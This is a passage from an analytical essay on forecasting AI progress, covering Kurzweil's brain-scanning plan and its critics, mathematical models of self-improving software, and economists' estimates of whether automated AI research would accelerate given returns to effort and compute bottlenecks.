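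So Kurzweil believed premise 2, in Brooks's sense, and put a number on it. The number rests on one man's memory of his own teams, but few people have offered any. Five doublings in thirty years would make programmers about 32 times as productive. Nobody knew whether that would be enough to produce human-level software by 2030, so Kurzweil could not rely on ordinary programming and needed another source for the software.

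### Copying the brain

Kurzweil proposed copying the brain. He wrote in 2001 that it already contained the software of intelligence. He expected researchers to first scan brains in thin frozen slices. By about 2030, they would send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living brain to record every connection. They would use these scans to work out how each region processes information, and then write programs that did the same.

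Kurzweil thought that reverse-engineering the brain would take less work than its size suggests. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, but he estimated that the genome that directs its growth contains only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. He concluded that most of the detail must come from repetition, random variation and learning, so engineers would need to copy only the much simpler design. As an example, he cited Lloyd Watts's model of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. A speech recognizer that used the model could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil called thirty years a conservative estimate for modelling all of the several hundred regions in detail.

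Kurzweil again used exponential trends to estimate the rate of software progress. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were each doubling about every year. AI Impacts points out that he neither compares this progress with hardware progress nor measures it in years, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time. Doubling the number of brain scans also need not double understanding of the brain.

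Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves disputed this step in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued mainly, in passages that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, that science faces a "complexity brake" because scientists need ever more specialized knowledge and ever more complicated theories as they learn more about a natural system. Progress in understanding the brain would therefore tend to slow down, while Kurzweil's forecast needed it to speed up. Major discoveries also come irregularly and can't be scheduled.

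AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* presents the argument as ruling out three routes to the software. The first is to understand the brain in scientific detail, which the complexity brake makes unlikely by 2045. The second is to duplicate a brain from scans without fully understanding it. Allen and Greaves replied that a modeller would still need to know how the parts behave, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes this analogy. The third route is to build something equivalent to a brain from scratch, and they thought AI research was far from that and not improving fast.

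Lincoln Cannon replied to Allen and Greaves within days in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011). He argued that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand, so the difficulty of understanding the brain need not delay the singularity. This answers their first objection but not their second, because a simulation still needs correct rules for the parts. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book and cited only the 2001 essay. He also used Grötschel's 43,000-fold gain to show that software improves exponentially. That was beside the point, because a faster way to solve a known mathematical problem does not explain how a brain works.

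AI Impacts judged that neither side had measured progress in brain science or AI well enough to settle the dispute, a fair judgment at the time.

### How capable AI arrived

Capable AI came from training large artificial neural networks on vast amounts of text, not from brain scans. No swarm of tiny robots has mapped a living brain, and the language models that now write programs owe little to models of particular brain regions. Their networks borrow a loose idea from the brain, many simple units with adjustable connections, but researchers had that idea before Kurzweil finished school.

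This counts against Kurzweil's main plan, but his 2001 essay lists several ways to get the software of intelligence. Besides brain scanning, it describes training "massively parallel neural nets", combined with other methods, to understand language, and then having computers read all of the world's literature. He expected computers to read and understand on their own by the second decade of the century. That date was slightly early, but this plan describes what happened far better than the one he called most compelling.

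It counts more heavily against Allen and Greaves. They wrote that nobody could create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, but researchers have made much progress without one. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but AI researchers avoided it through training, which can find a network that works even when nobody can explain how. A year after their article, AlexNet became the best image-recognition program in the world through training. Cannon was right that understanding was optional, though he too expected scanning to be the way to do without it.

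Trained networks also avoid part of the problem Lanier complained about. Kurzweil had told him that self-organizing methods such as neural nets could become more complex without becoming more brittle, and a language model can usually handle a misspelt word or a badly worded question that would stop an ordinary program. But it may give a wrong answer with no sign of failure. Lanier's warning about machine programmers also still applies, because the code a language model writes is ordinary code, which has to work with the existing code around it and can break like any other code.

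Kurzweil was right on a more basic point, as more computation did turn out to matter enormously. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, researchers had too little computing power to test early learning machines properly when he started out in the 1960s, but he never doubted that computers would catch up. In terms of his model, though, spending (*N*) contributed more of the increase in computation than he predicted, and the price-performance of chips (*V*) contributed less.

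### What other experts expect

Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI was once far from the mainstream. He told Science Friday that after he announced it in 1999, about a thousand people came to a Stanford conference to discuss it, and their average estimate was a hundred years. These figures come from his memory rather than a published survey. Markoff (2016), a New York Times reporter, wrote that most AI researchers still discounted the idea of an intelligence explosion.

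*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace, Harlan Stewart and colleagues, reports the results of the largest survey. AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023, and their combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 machines working unaided could do every task better and more cheaply than people. This forecast should be compared with Kurzweil's date of 2029, when he expected human-level machines, rather than with his later date of 2045. The researchers' date is 18 years after his.

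Their answers also depended heavily on the wording. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date they gave a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, since an occupation is mostly a bundle of tasks. The answers also shift over time, and the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before.

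Researchers in the survey assessed the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A little over half thought the argument was at least about as likely as not to be broadly correct. The question didn't include the long-run price of computation, and someone could accept the argument while rejecting all of Kurzweil's trend curves.

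## Mathematical models of self-improving software

Kurzweil's model gives exponential growth as long as spending stays the same. Other researchers assumed stronger feedback and got growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord credits an early model of this kind to Ray Solomonoff, who studied how machines could learn from data. As Ord retells it, the model is the speed explosion Chalmers described, in which the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so that infinitely many fit into four years.

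### Researchers that run on the chips they improve

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let machines join the human scientists gradually. At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. He supposed that this pace depended on the number of computer scientists, so the cost would halve every two years once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones. His model has two equations:

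d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *ac*

Here *c* is the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on artificial scientists. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the human community. The constant *a* is 0.173, which makes *x* double every four years if *c* stays at 1.

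The two equations combine into one for the size of the community:

d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *a*(*c*² − 1)/2

Once the community is large, doubling it roughly quadruples the rate at which it grows, so *c* reaches infinity at a finite date however small *R* is. By Solomonoff's figures, this takes about 4½ years if *R* is 1, 11 years if it is 0.1, and 21½ years if it is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

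Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost 10 million dollars in 1985. He thought ten thousand such machines, costing 100 billion dollars, would match the computer science community. If the cost kept halving at a steady rate for forty years, it would fall to about 100 million dollars by 2025, and spending 10 million a year after that would lead to infinity around 2036. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" and expected growth of at least a hundredfold. The schedule also depended on software that could do the scientists' work, and he thought the theory behind it might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

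The weak point is the second equation, which assumes that each halving of the cost takes the same amount of research. Chip makers have needed more and more researchers and capital to sustain Moore's law, and faster thinking doesn't make building a chip factory much faster. Solomonoff knew that his result depended on the cost continuing to fall. He thought the technologies then foreseeable could keep it falling for a while, but that past performance was the only basis for expecting it to fall further.

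In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec investigated how strong the feedback has to be. He began by assuming that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. For example, if a new algorithm halves the work and a new chip layout doubles the computation from the same parts, the computer becomes four times as fast. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. But if computers add the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

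Moravec thought this assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. If speed is proportional to knowledge, as in Kurzweil's model, growth is only exponential, but if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge, growth still reaches infinity in finite time. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003) locates the boundary more exactly with the equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*^*p*, which gives a mathematical singularity for any *p* above 1. If *x* starts at 1, the singularity comes at time 1/(*p* − 1), which is 1 for *p* = 2, 10 for *p* = 1.1, and 100 for *p* = 1.01.

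Ord explains the same boundary using generations of machines. If the second generation works twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast, and so on, the generations take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … of the first one's time, and the total grows without limit. If the speeds instead rise as 1, 4, 9, 16 …, the total is only about 1.64 times the first generation's time, so infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Speed therefore doesn't have to double with each generation, as it does in the speed explosion, but the whole process of making a new generation has to get faster, including any manufacturing.

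### The growth equation

Recent models often hold the chips fixed and let programs improve programs. Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed to describe how research adds to technology:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of the software, and *E* is effective research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for how fast and how well they work.

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is ½, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.

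The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves. With a constant research workforce, the software doubles in quality at regular intervals if β is 0. If β is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and if β is 2, it takes four times as long.

Companies can offset a positive β by hiring. To keep software doubling at a steady pace, they have to make *E*^λ grow as fast as *A*^β, so each doubling of the workforce sustains λ/β doublings of the software. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research effort. If λ is 1 and β is ½, for example, doubling the workforce sustains two doublings of the software.

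When AI does all the research, better software provides more research labour. If a new method halves the computation an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The effect is less clear when an improvement makes each copy more capable instead. Chan and colleagues assume that this also raises *E* in proportion, but they call the assumption potentially questionable and note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Ord observes that when the gains come from efficiency, the model describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence.

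Substituting *E* = *kA* into the growth equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1+λ−β)

where *k* and *c* are constants. Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, but calling it *p*, as in Moravec's equation, keeps it separate from λ/β. The percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so it falls as the software improves if λ is smaller than β, and rises if λ is larger. The table shows one example of each case, with a first doubling that takes 12 months.

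| Progress | λ | β | *r* = λ/β | *p* = 1 + λ − β | Length of successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Accelerating | 1 | ½ | 2 | 1½ | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

The threshold is *r* = 1 because doubling the software doubles the research labour, which is enough to sustain *r* further doublings at the same pace. If *r* is above 1, there is more labour than the next doubling needs to keep that pace, so the pace rises. In the accelerating example, infinitely many doublings would take about 41 months in total.

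Fading progress still continues, though its percentage growth keeps falling. In the first row of the table, *A* eventually grows in proportion to the square of time, so it passes every level. Progress can also speed up sharply for a while when *r* is below 1, if automation suddenly adds a lot of labour. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after full automation, AI researchers would outnumber the leading human ones by orders of magnitude.

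If automation multiplies research labour by 100, with λ and β as in the first row, progress immediately becomes ten times as fast, since 100^½ is 10. It slows to its old pace only after the software has become 100 times as good. If the old pace was one doubling a year, this hundredfold gain takes a little over two and a half years instead of more than six and a half. A value of *r* below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration but still allows a large one-time gain.

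*r* also doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates, because that depends on the difference between λ and β rather than their ratio. In the last row of the table, *r* is 2 and each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. If λ were 0.2 and β were 0.1, *r* would still be 2, but each doubling would take 93 per cent as long as the one before.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace at the frontier. The next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months.

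For the growth rate to rise tenfold, *A* has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings, which take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then the software is about 500 times as good as it was at the start, and progress that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks.

If the doublings continue for ever, their lengths add up to 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or just under 19 months. The model's pace therefore goes from ten times the original to infinity in less than two months, which is a good reason to distrust the last part of its projection. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. They add that economists have tested such equations against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than any growth in this example.

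The value of λ is also suspicious. If it is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord, following the usual theory, takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. Researchers might help one another enough to push λ above 1, but the high value could also come from poor data on the number of researchers.

The result depends heavily on the gap between λ and β. If the gap is 0.1 instead of 0.39, progress takes about five years to become ten times as fast. The software also has to become ten billion times as good, compared with about 370 times when the gap is 0.39, because the growth rate rises only as *A*^0.1. There may not be room for that much improvement on the same chips. If there isn't, software with *r* slightly above 1 would reach its limits before progress had sped up very much.

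### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With a fixed exponent *p*, any growth faster than exponential leads to a mathematical singularity. Ord shows that this is a consequence of making progress depend on a power of *A*. He considers a general rule, d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*). At level *A*, a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the time needed to climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity is

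*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

There is a mathematical singularity if this total is finite. It is finite when *f*(*A*) is *A*^*p* and *p* is above 1, but it is infinite when *f*(*A*) is *A* log *A*, even though *A* log *A* also outgrows *A*. The solution in that case is

*A* = *A*₀^(e^*t*)

This is a double exponential. If *A* starts at 10, it is about 500 at time 1, 24 million at time 2 and 10²⁰ at time 3. The growth rate keeps rising, but *A* is finite at every time.

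According to Ord, Kurzweil argued in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec that *A* log *A* was more plausible than a power of *A* above 1 because it avoided the infinity. Ord independently arrived at the same justification for this form, in which *A* could represent the number of AI researchers and log *A* how much each one contributes. Each researcher's contribution would rise slowly as the number grows because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Ord admits that smooth equations like these produce this kind of growth only under narrow conditions, and that a little duplication of effort would be enough to prevent it.

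The possibility still makes measurements harder to interpret. Under the *A* log *A* rule, the exponent at any moment is 1 + 1/ln *A*, about 1.14 when *A* is a thousand and 1.07 when it is a million. Researchers who measured it would find *p* above 1 each time and might forecast a mathematical singularity that never comes. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can be evidence for or against an explosion but can't settle whether one will happen, because that depends on *f*(*A*) at levels nobody has reached.

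### Generation time

Growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite is much more likely in a model that includes generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes. A differential equation treats this time as zero, so every improvement feeds back instantly.

Suppose that d*A*/d*t* = *A*², with *A* starting at 1 and time measured in generations of three months. The smooth equation reaches infinity after one generation. If the gain instead arrives in one step at the end of each generation, the rule becomes

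*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *A*ₙ²

and *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Growing more than three-million-fold in 15 months is extraordinary, but *A* is finite after every step, and only a finite number of steps fit into any period.

A mathematical singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord proves that a model with steps has a singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and *A* grows without limit as the generations continue forever. The condition on *A* is easy to meet, since it holds if *A* grows by 1 in every generation, or even by 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

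The condition on time is much stricter. Ord imagines a system that grows by a factor of 2^*A* in each generation but never reaches infinity, because its generation time shrinks only as 1/*n*, where *n* is the generation number. Another system gains only 1/*n* in each generation but reaches infinity because its generation time shrinks as 1/*n*^1.01. Falling doubling times therefore don't prove that a singularity is coming. If every generation takes three months but brings a larger percentage gain than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays the same.

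Feedback loops vary widely in speed. An AI system can rewrite its tool-management code in seconds, but developing a better pre-training method takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord thinks the quick loops would soon run out of improvements if the rest of the system stayed the same.

He doubts that generation times can fall without limit, so he finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. As AI took over the research, generation times would fall and growth would be faster than exponential. Once generation times stopped falling, growth would become exponential again, but much steeper than before. It would level off as the software approached a ceiling, which might come from the design of neural networks, the chips or a shortage of training data. The speed-up could still be dangerous,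 because if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

Generation time also affects the 17-month example. The last of the nine doublings takes about two weeks, but a leading training run takes three months or more. If developers can put improved AI researchers to work only once every three months, and the other assumptions stay the same, the growth rate takes about 27 months instead of 17 to rise tenfold, and the software never becomes infinitely good.

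### Whether better minds get harder to design

The growth equation does not fix the value of β, and several critics have argued that the difficulty of designing a better mind grows faster than minds improve. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, made a version of this argument in 2018 for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, using chess programs as his example. Their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while their computing power and algorithms had improved exponentially.

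If designing machines is like playing chess, a machine needs exponentially more intelligence to get linearly better at it. Felten modeled this by making intelligence grow at a rate proportional to its logarithm. Intelligence then grows roughly as *t* log *t*, only slightly faster than a straight line. A logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power, so *p* in the growth equation is practically 0. That requires β to be about 1 + λ, and if λ is at most 1, *r* is at most about ½.

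The straight line depends on the choice of scale, however. Ord points out that Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so when the rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. The same progress looks like *p* = 0 on the rating scale and *p* = 1 on the odds scale. To find the *p* that matters, researchers would have to measure how much more *research* a better machine gets done.

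Under the *A* log *A* rule, a growth rate can rise for ever and still be finite on every date, so the impossibility of an infinite growth rate doesn't rule out growth faster than exponential. Felten also treated such growth as already ruled out, apparently for that reason. His warning that rapid improvement in one quantity need not transform everything else is more convincing. By his estimate, computing power had improved ten-billion-fold over several decades, yet people's health had improved far more slowly. Even if software did accelerate, other technology might not keep up.

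The novelist Ramez Naam made a similar argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He thought an AI system was unlikely to improve itself very suddenly because large problems are so difficult. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by Gwern, quotes his main example, the simulation of molecules. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but the problem is still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need computation proportional to *N*², where *N* is the size of the problem.

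Naam suggested that designing intelligence might be an *N*² problem too. In that case, he wrote, an AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The figure is the square root of 2 divided by 2. But the same calculation contradicts his example, because a team with an intelligence of 1 could design only a machine with an intelligence of 1 and so could not have built the first system.

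A follow-up post by Naam avoids the contradiction. It assumes that a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2, and that creating 2 units of intelligence is four times as hard as creating 1. Each new mind's intelligence is then twice the square root of its creator's, so the series runs 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4 and levels off at 4.

Intelligence levels off in this model because every mind designs its successor from scratch. Programmers normally keep the existing program and work only on the improvement. If AIs do the same, reaching intelligence *A* takes a total effort of *A*² over the whole project. With AI labour proportional to *A*, intelligence then grows linearly, without levelling off or exploding. This corresponds to λ = 1, β = 2 and *p* = 0 in the growth equation.

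More generally, if the total effort is proportional to *A*^β, then β is the same as in the growth equation, with λ equal to 1. Naam's conclusion that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway therefore means that β is above 1. He also thought the difficulty might well be exponential, in which case β would rise without limit as minds improved. Naam and the modellers who expect an explosion could accept the same equation and disagree only about β.

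Gwern replies that these steep difficulties usually apply to exact solutions in the worst case, and people rarely need those. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a hard problem, but programs have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest length. An AI system that designs its successor likewise needs only a better design, not the best one. This suggests that β may be lower than the theory of hard problems implies, but it doesn't show that β is lower than λ.

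Gwern also objects that Naam assumes fixed resources, whereas a powerful AI system could obtain more computers. But the feedback loop would then have to wait for people or machines to build them. In a friendly reply to Naam, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compares the whole question to Drake's equation for the number of extraterrestrial civilizations, which depends on several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

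Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied to such arguments in 2013. He agreed that the outcome depends on how much each gain in intelligence contributes to further gains, but he thought history showed little sign of steeply diminishing returns. One of his examples was human evolution. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and the later gains did not take vastly longer than the earlier ones, even though natural selection itself did not become more intelligent.

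In the growth equation, evolution therefore resembles research by a workforce that never improves. With *E* constant, a β of 2 would make each doubling take four times as long as the one before, so Yudkowsky's example suggests a lower β. Linear growth under constant effort corresponds to a β of 1. If λ is 1, this is the highest β that allows exponential growth once the minds do the designing themselves.

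The comparison is loose because brain size is a poor measure of ability, and nobody knows how either translates into the *A* of the growth equation. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger once tools and language made intelligence more useful. If so, the effort *E* rose instead of staying constant, which would partly explain why the later gains came quickly, and β could be higher than the example suggests.

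## Estimates of whether the feedback loop would speed up

Once AI does all the research, progress in self-improving software accelerates only if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. People still do much of the research, so economists estimate *r* from the years when people did nearly all of it, and assume that *r* will be the same when AI does it all.

### Dividing progress by effort

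Software keeps doubling at a steady pace only if *E*^λ grows as fast as *A*^β. While progress is steady, therefore,

*r* = λ/β = (growth rate of software quality)/(growth rate of research effort)

A program's efficiency and the number of researchers working on it are easiest to measure in doublings. If efficiency doubles six times while the number of researchers doubles four times, *r* is 6/4, or 1.5.

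Economists have made the same comparison for many technologies. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers therefore doubled a little over four times in those four decades, while chip density, at one doubling every two years, doubled about 21 times. That puts *r* for chips at about 5. Forethought gives about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, and warns that both figures may be somewhat too high.

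A technology can therefore need more and more researchers and still have an *r* far above 1. Chip progress never became a runaway feedback loop despite such an *r*, because people did most of the research and better chips do not produce more people. Chan and colleagues add that Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as staff. In a software loop on fixed chips, only the labour grows, so the relevant *r* is lower.

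Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) applied the method to software in *Estimating Idea Production*. They measured effort by the number of researchers in a field, so their estimates count labour, unlike those from the solver benchmarks. Forethought lists the central values.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
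| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's report on automated AI research, adjusted the measured values. They thought gains made after pre-training might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities, which efficiency figures largely miss, might plausibly double it again. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. Each adjustment is a judgement rather than a measurement, and each is large enough to move *r* across the threshold.

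### Three fields of AI research

The most direct estimates for AI come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured output using existing estimates of how fast efficiency had improved in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured effort by counting research in each field in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Ho and Whitfill say they counted papers, but Chan and colleagues describe the same measure as the number of different authors. The two counts would give different answers if researchers now publish more papers each than they used to.

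The central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90 per cent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below it. Taken at face value, the figures favour acceleration in all three fields but establish it only for language models.

Even for language models, the interval covers only statistical uncertainty. Measuring research effort by counting papers on language leaves out work in other fields that language models draw on. The Transformer, for example, uses "residual connections", shortcuts that let information skip layers of a network, which owe much to computer vision. Omitting a field biases *r* only if its workforce grew at a different rate from the one counted. If it grew more slowly, the measured growth in effort is too high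 and the estimate of *r* is too low.

On the output side, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, not a yearly record, so they had to assume steady progress. Developers' computing budgets also grew enormously in those years. The method may therefore attribute to researchers some progress that came from larger experiments, or from designs such as the Transformer that save more computation at larger scale. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias *r* upwards.

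As a check, Ho and Whitfill also made a second kind of estimate, from OpenAI's staff and computing budget between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, compute about 3.7-fold and software efficiency about threefold. In natural logarithms, these rates are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. They gave compute two thirds of the weight in research effort, because it took roughly two thirds of the research budget. The formula then gives

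*r* = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate is just below the threshold, but it is at least as uncertain as the estimates of how fast AI software improves. The later frontier estimate, that efficiency rises sixfold a year, gives an *r* of about 1.6. Ho's best guess of tenfold a year gives 2.0, and the ends of his interval, twofold and fiftyfold, give 0.6 and 3.4. Better counts of researchers would not help much until somebody narrows that range.

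### A value of λ above the usual ceiling

Ho and Whitfill's exponents average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 across the three fields. The example in which progress becomes ten times as fast in 17 months uses these values. Growth theory usually assumes that λ is at most 1, and Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They attribute the high values to a shortage of data and hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either exponent alone.

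λ and β come from the same fit, so cutting λ to 1 also lowers β. The higher λ is, the more the growing workforce should have sped up progress, and the higher β must be to explain why progress stayed steady. Cutting λ to 1 but leaving β at 1.01 would give *r* = 1/1.01, or 0.99, and no explosion, but that β was fitted with the higher λ.

Steady progress determines only the ratio of the exponents, *r*. If λ falls from 1.40 to 1, β has to fall from 1.01 to 0.72 to keep *r* at about 1.39. The loop still accelerates, but the gap between λ and β shrinks from 0.39 to 0.28, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. Re-estimating the exponents with the ceiling built in would probably change *r* as well, since the data are too noisy to determine it exactly.

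### Researchers without experiments

All these values describe a period in which the numbers of researchers and computers both increased, whereas a software loop would increase only the number of researchers. The compute bottleneck is the limit on software progress from having a fixed amount of computation for experiments, however many researchers there are.

How tight the bottleneck is depends on whether thinking can replace experimenting. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, in a formula that combines research compute *K* and research labour *L* into effective research effort:

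*F* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a team with more researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing them more carefully. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the extra researchers have to wait for compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, *K*^γ*L*^(1−γ).

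This illustration uses equal weights and fixed compute. The table shows the factor by which effective effort rises as the number of researchers grows.

| σ | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| ½ | 1.98 | 2.00 |

In the last row, a laboratory that already has 100 times its old staff gains almost nothing from another hundredfold increase.

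Even the middle case reverses Ho and Whitfill's result. With compute fixed, only labour's share of the effort can grow, so the loop accelerates only if (1 − γ)*r* is above 1. They put compute's share at two thirds, which makes (1 − γ)*r* a third of *r*. Their range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, below the threshold. If the inputs are complements, no ordinary value of *r* makes the loop accelerate. It would accelerate only if β were below 0, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

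Software progress can speed up greatly before a bottleneck limits it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which unlimited AI labour makes software progress at most about 30 times as fast. That limit rules out a mathematical singularity, but progress that would have taken a year at the original pace would take about 12 days at the maximum.

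### Two estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changes in the price of compute relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If that relative price halves and companies use more than twice as much compute per employee, then compute is replacing labour. If they use less than twice as much, the two are complements.

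The first version of the estimate counts raw computation. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose. The estimated σ is 2.58, so halving the relative price of compute raises the amount per employee about sixfold. On this evidence, thinking can replace experiments fairly easily.

The second version counts experiments the size of a leading training run, on the theory that smaller ones reveal too little. Leading runs grew faster than chip prices fell, so the price of one such experiment rose, and it rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as if they could not use researchers instead. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers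 are useless without extra experiments.

The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions about the loop. The first version has the better data, but accounting for the size of training runs changed the answer, which should not have happened if that version were correct. The second version depends heavily on a figure that Whitfill and Wu could not observe. They assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed.

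The one-third figure is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. That puts the ratio of experiments to training at nine to one instead of one to three, though the two sources may define training differently. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

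### Whether small experiments are enough

Critics of the raw-compute version pointed out that if software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many experiments of a given quality. Both inputs double, so effective effort doubles whatever σ is, and the threshold goes back to *r* = 1. Whitfill replied that anyone who accepts this must also reject the estimate of 2.58 and estimate σ again, because that figure understates how fast compute became cheaper.

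This escape works only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed quality. If they have to test each idea at the scale of the best current model, better software does not let them run more tests, because developers also use the savings to improve that model. The number of full-scale tests depends on how many chips are available for research and how many each training run uses, and neither changes in a software loop.

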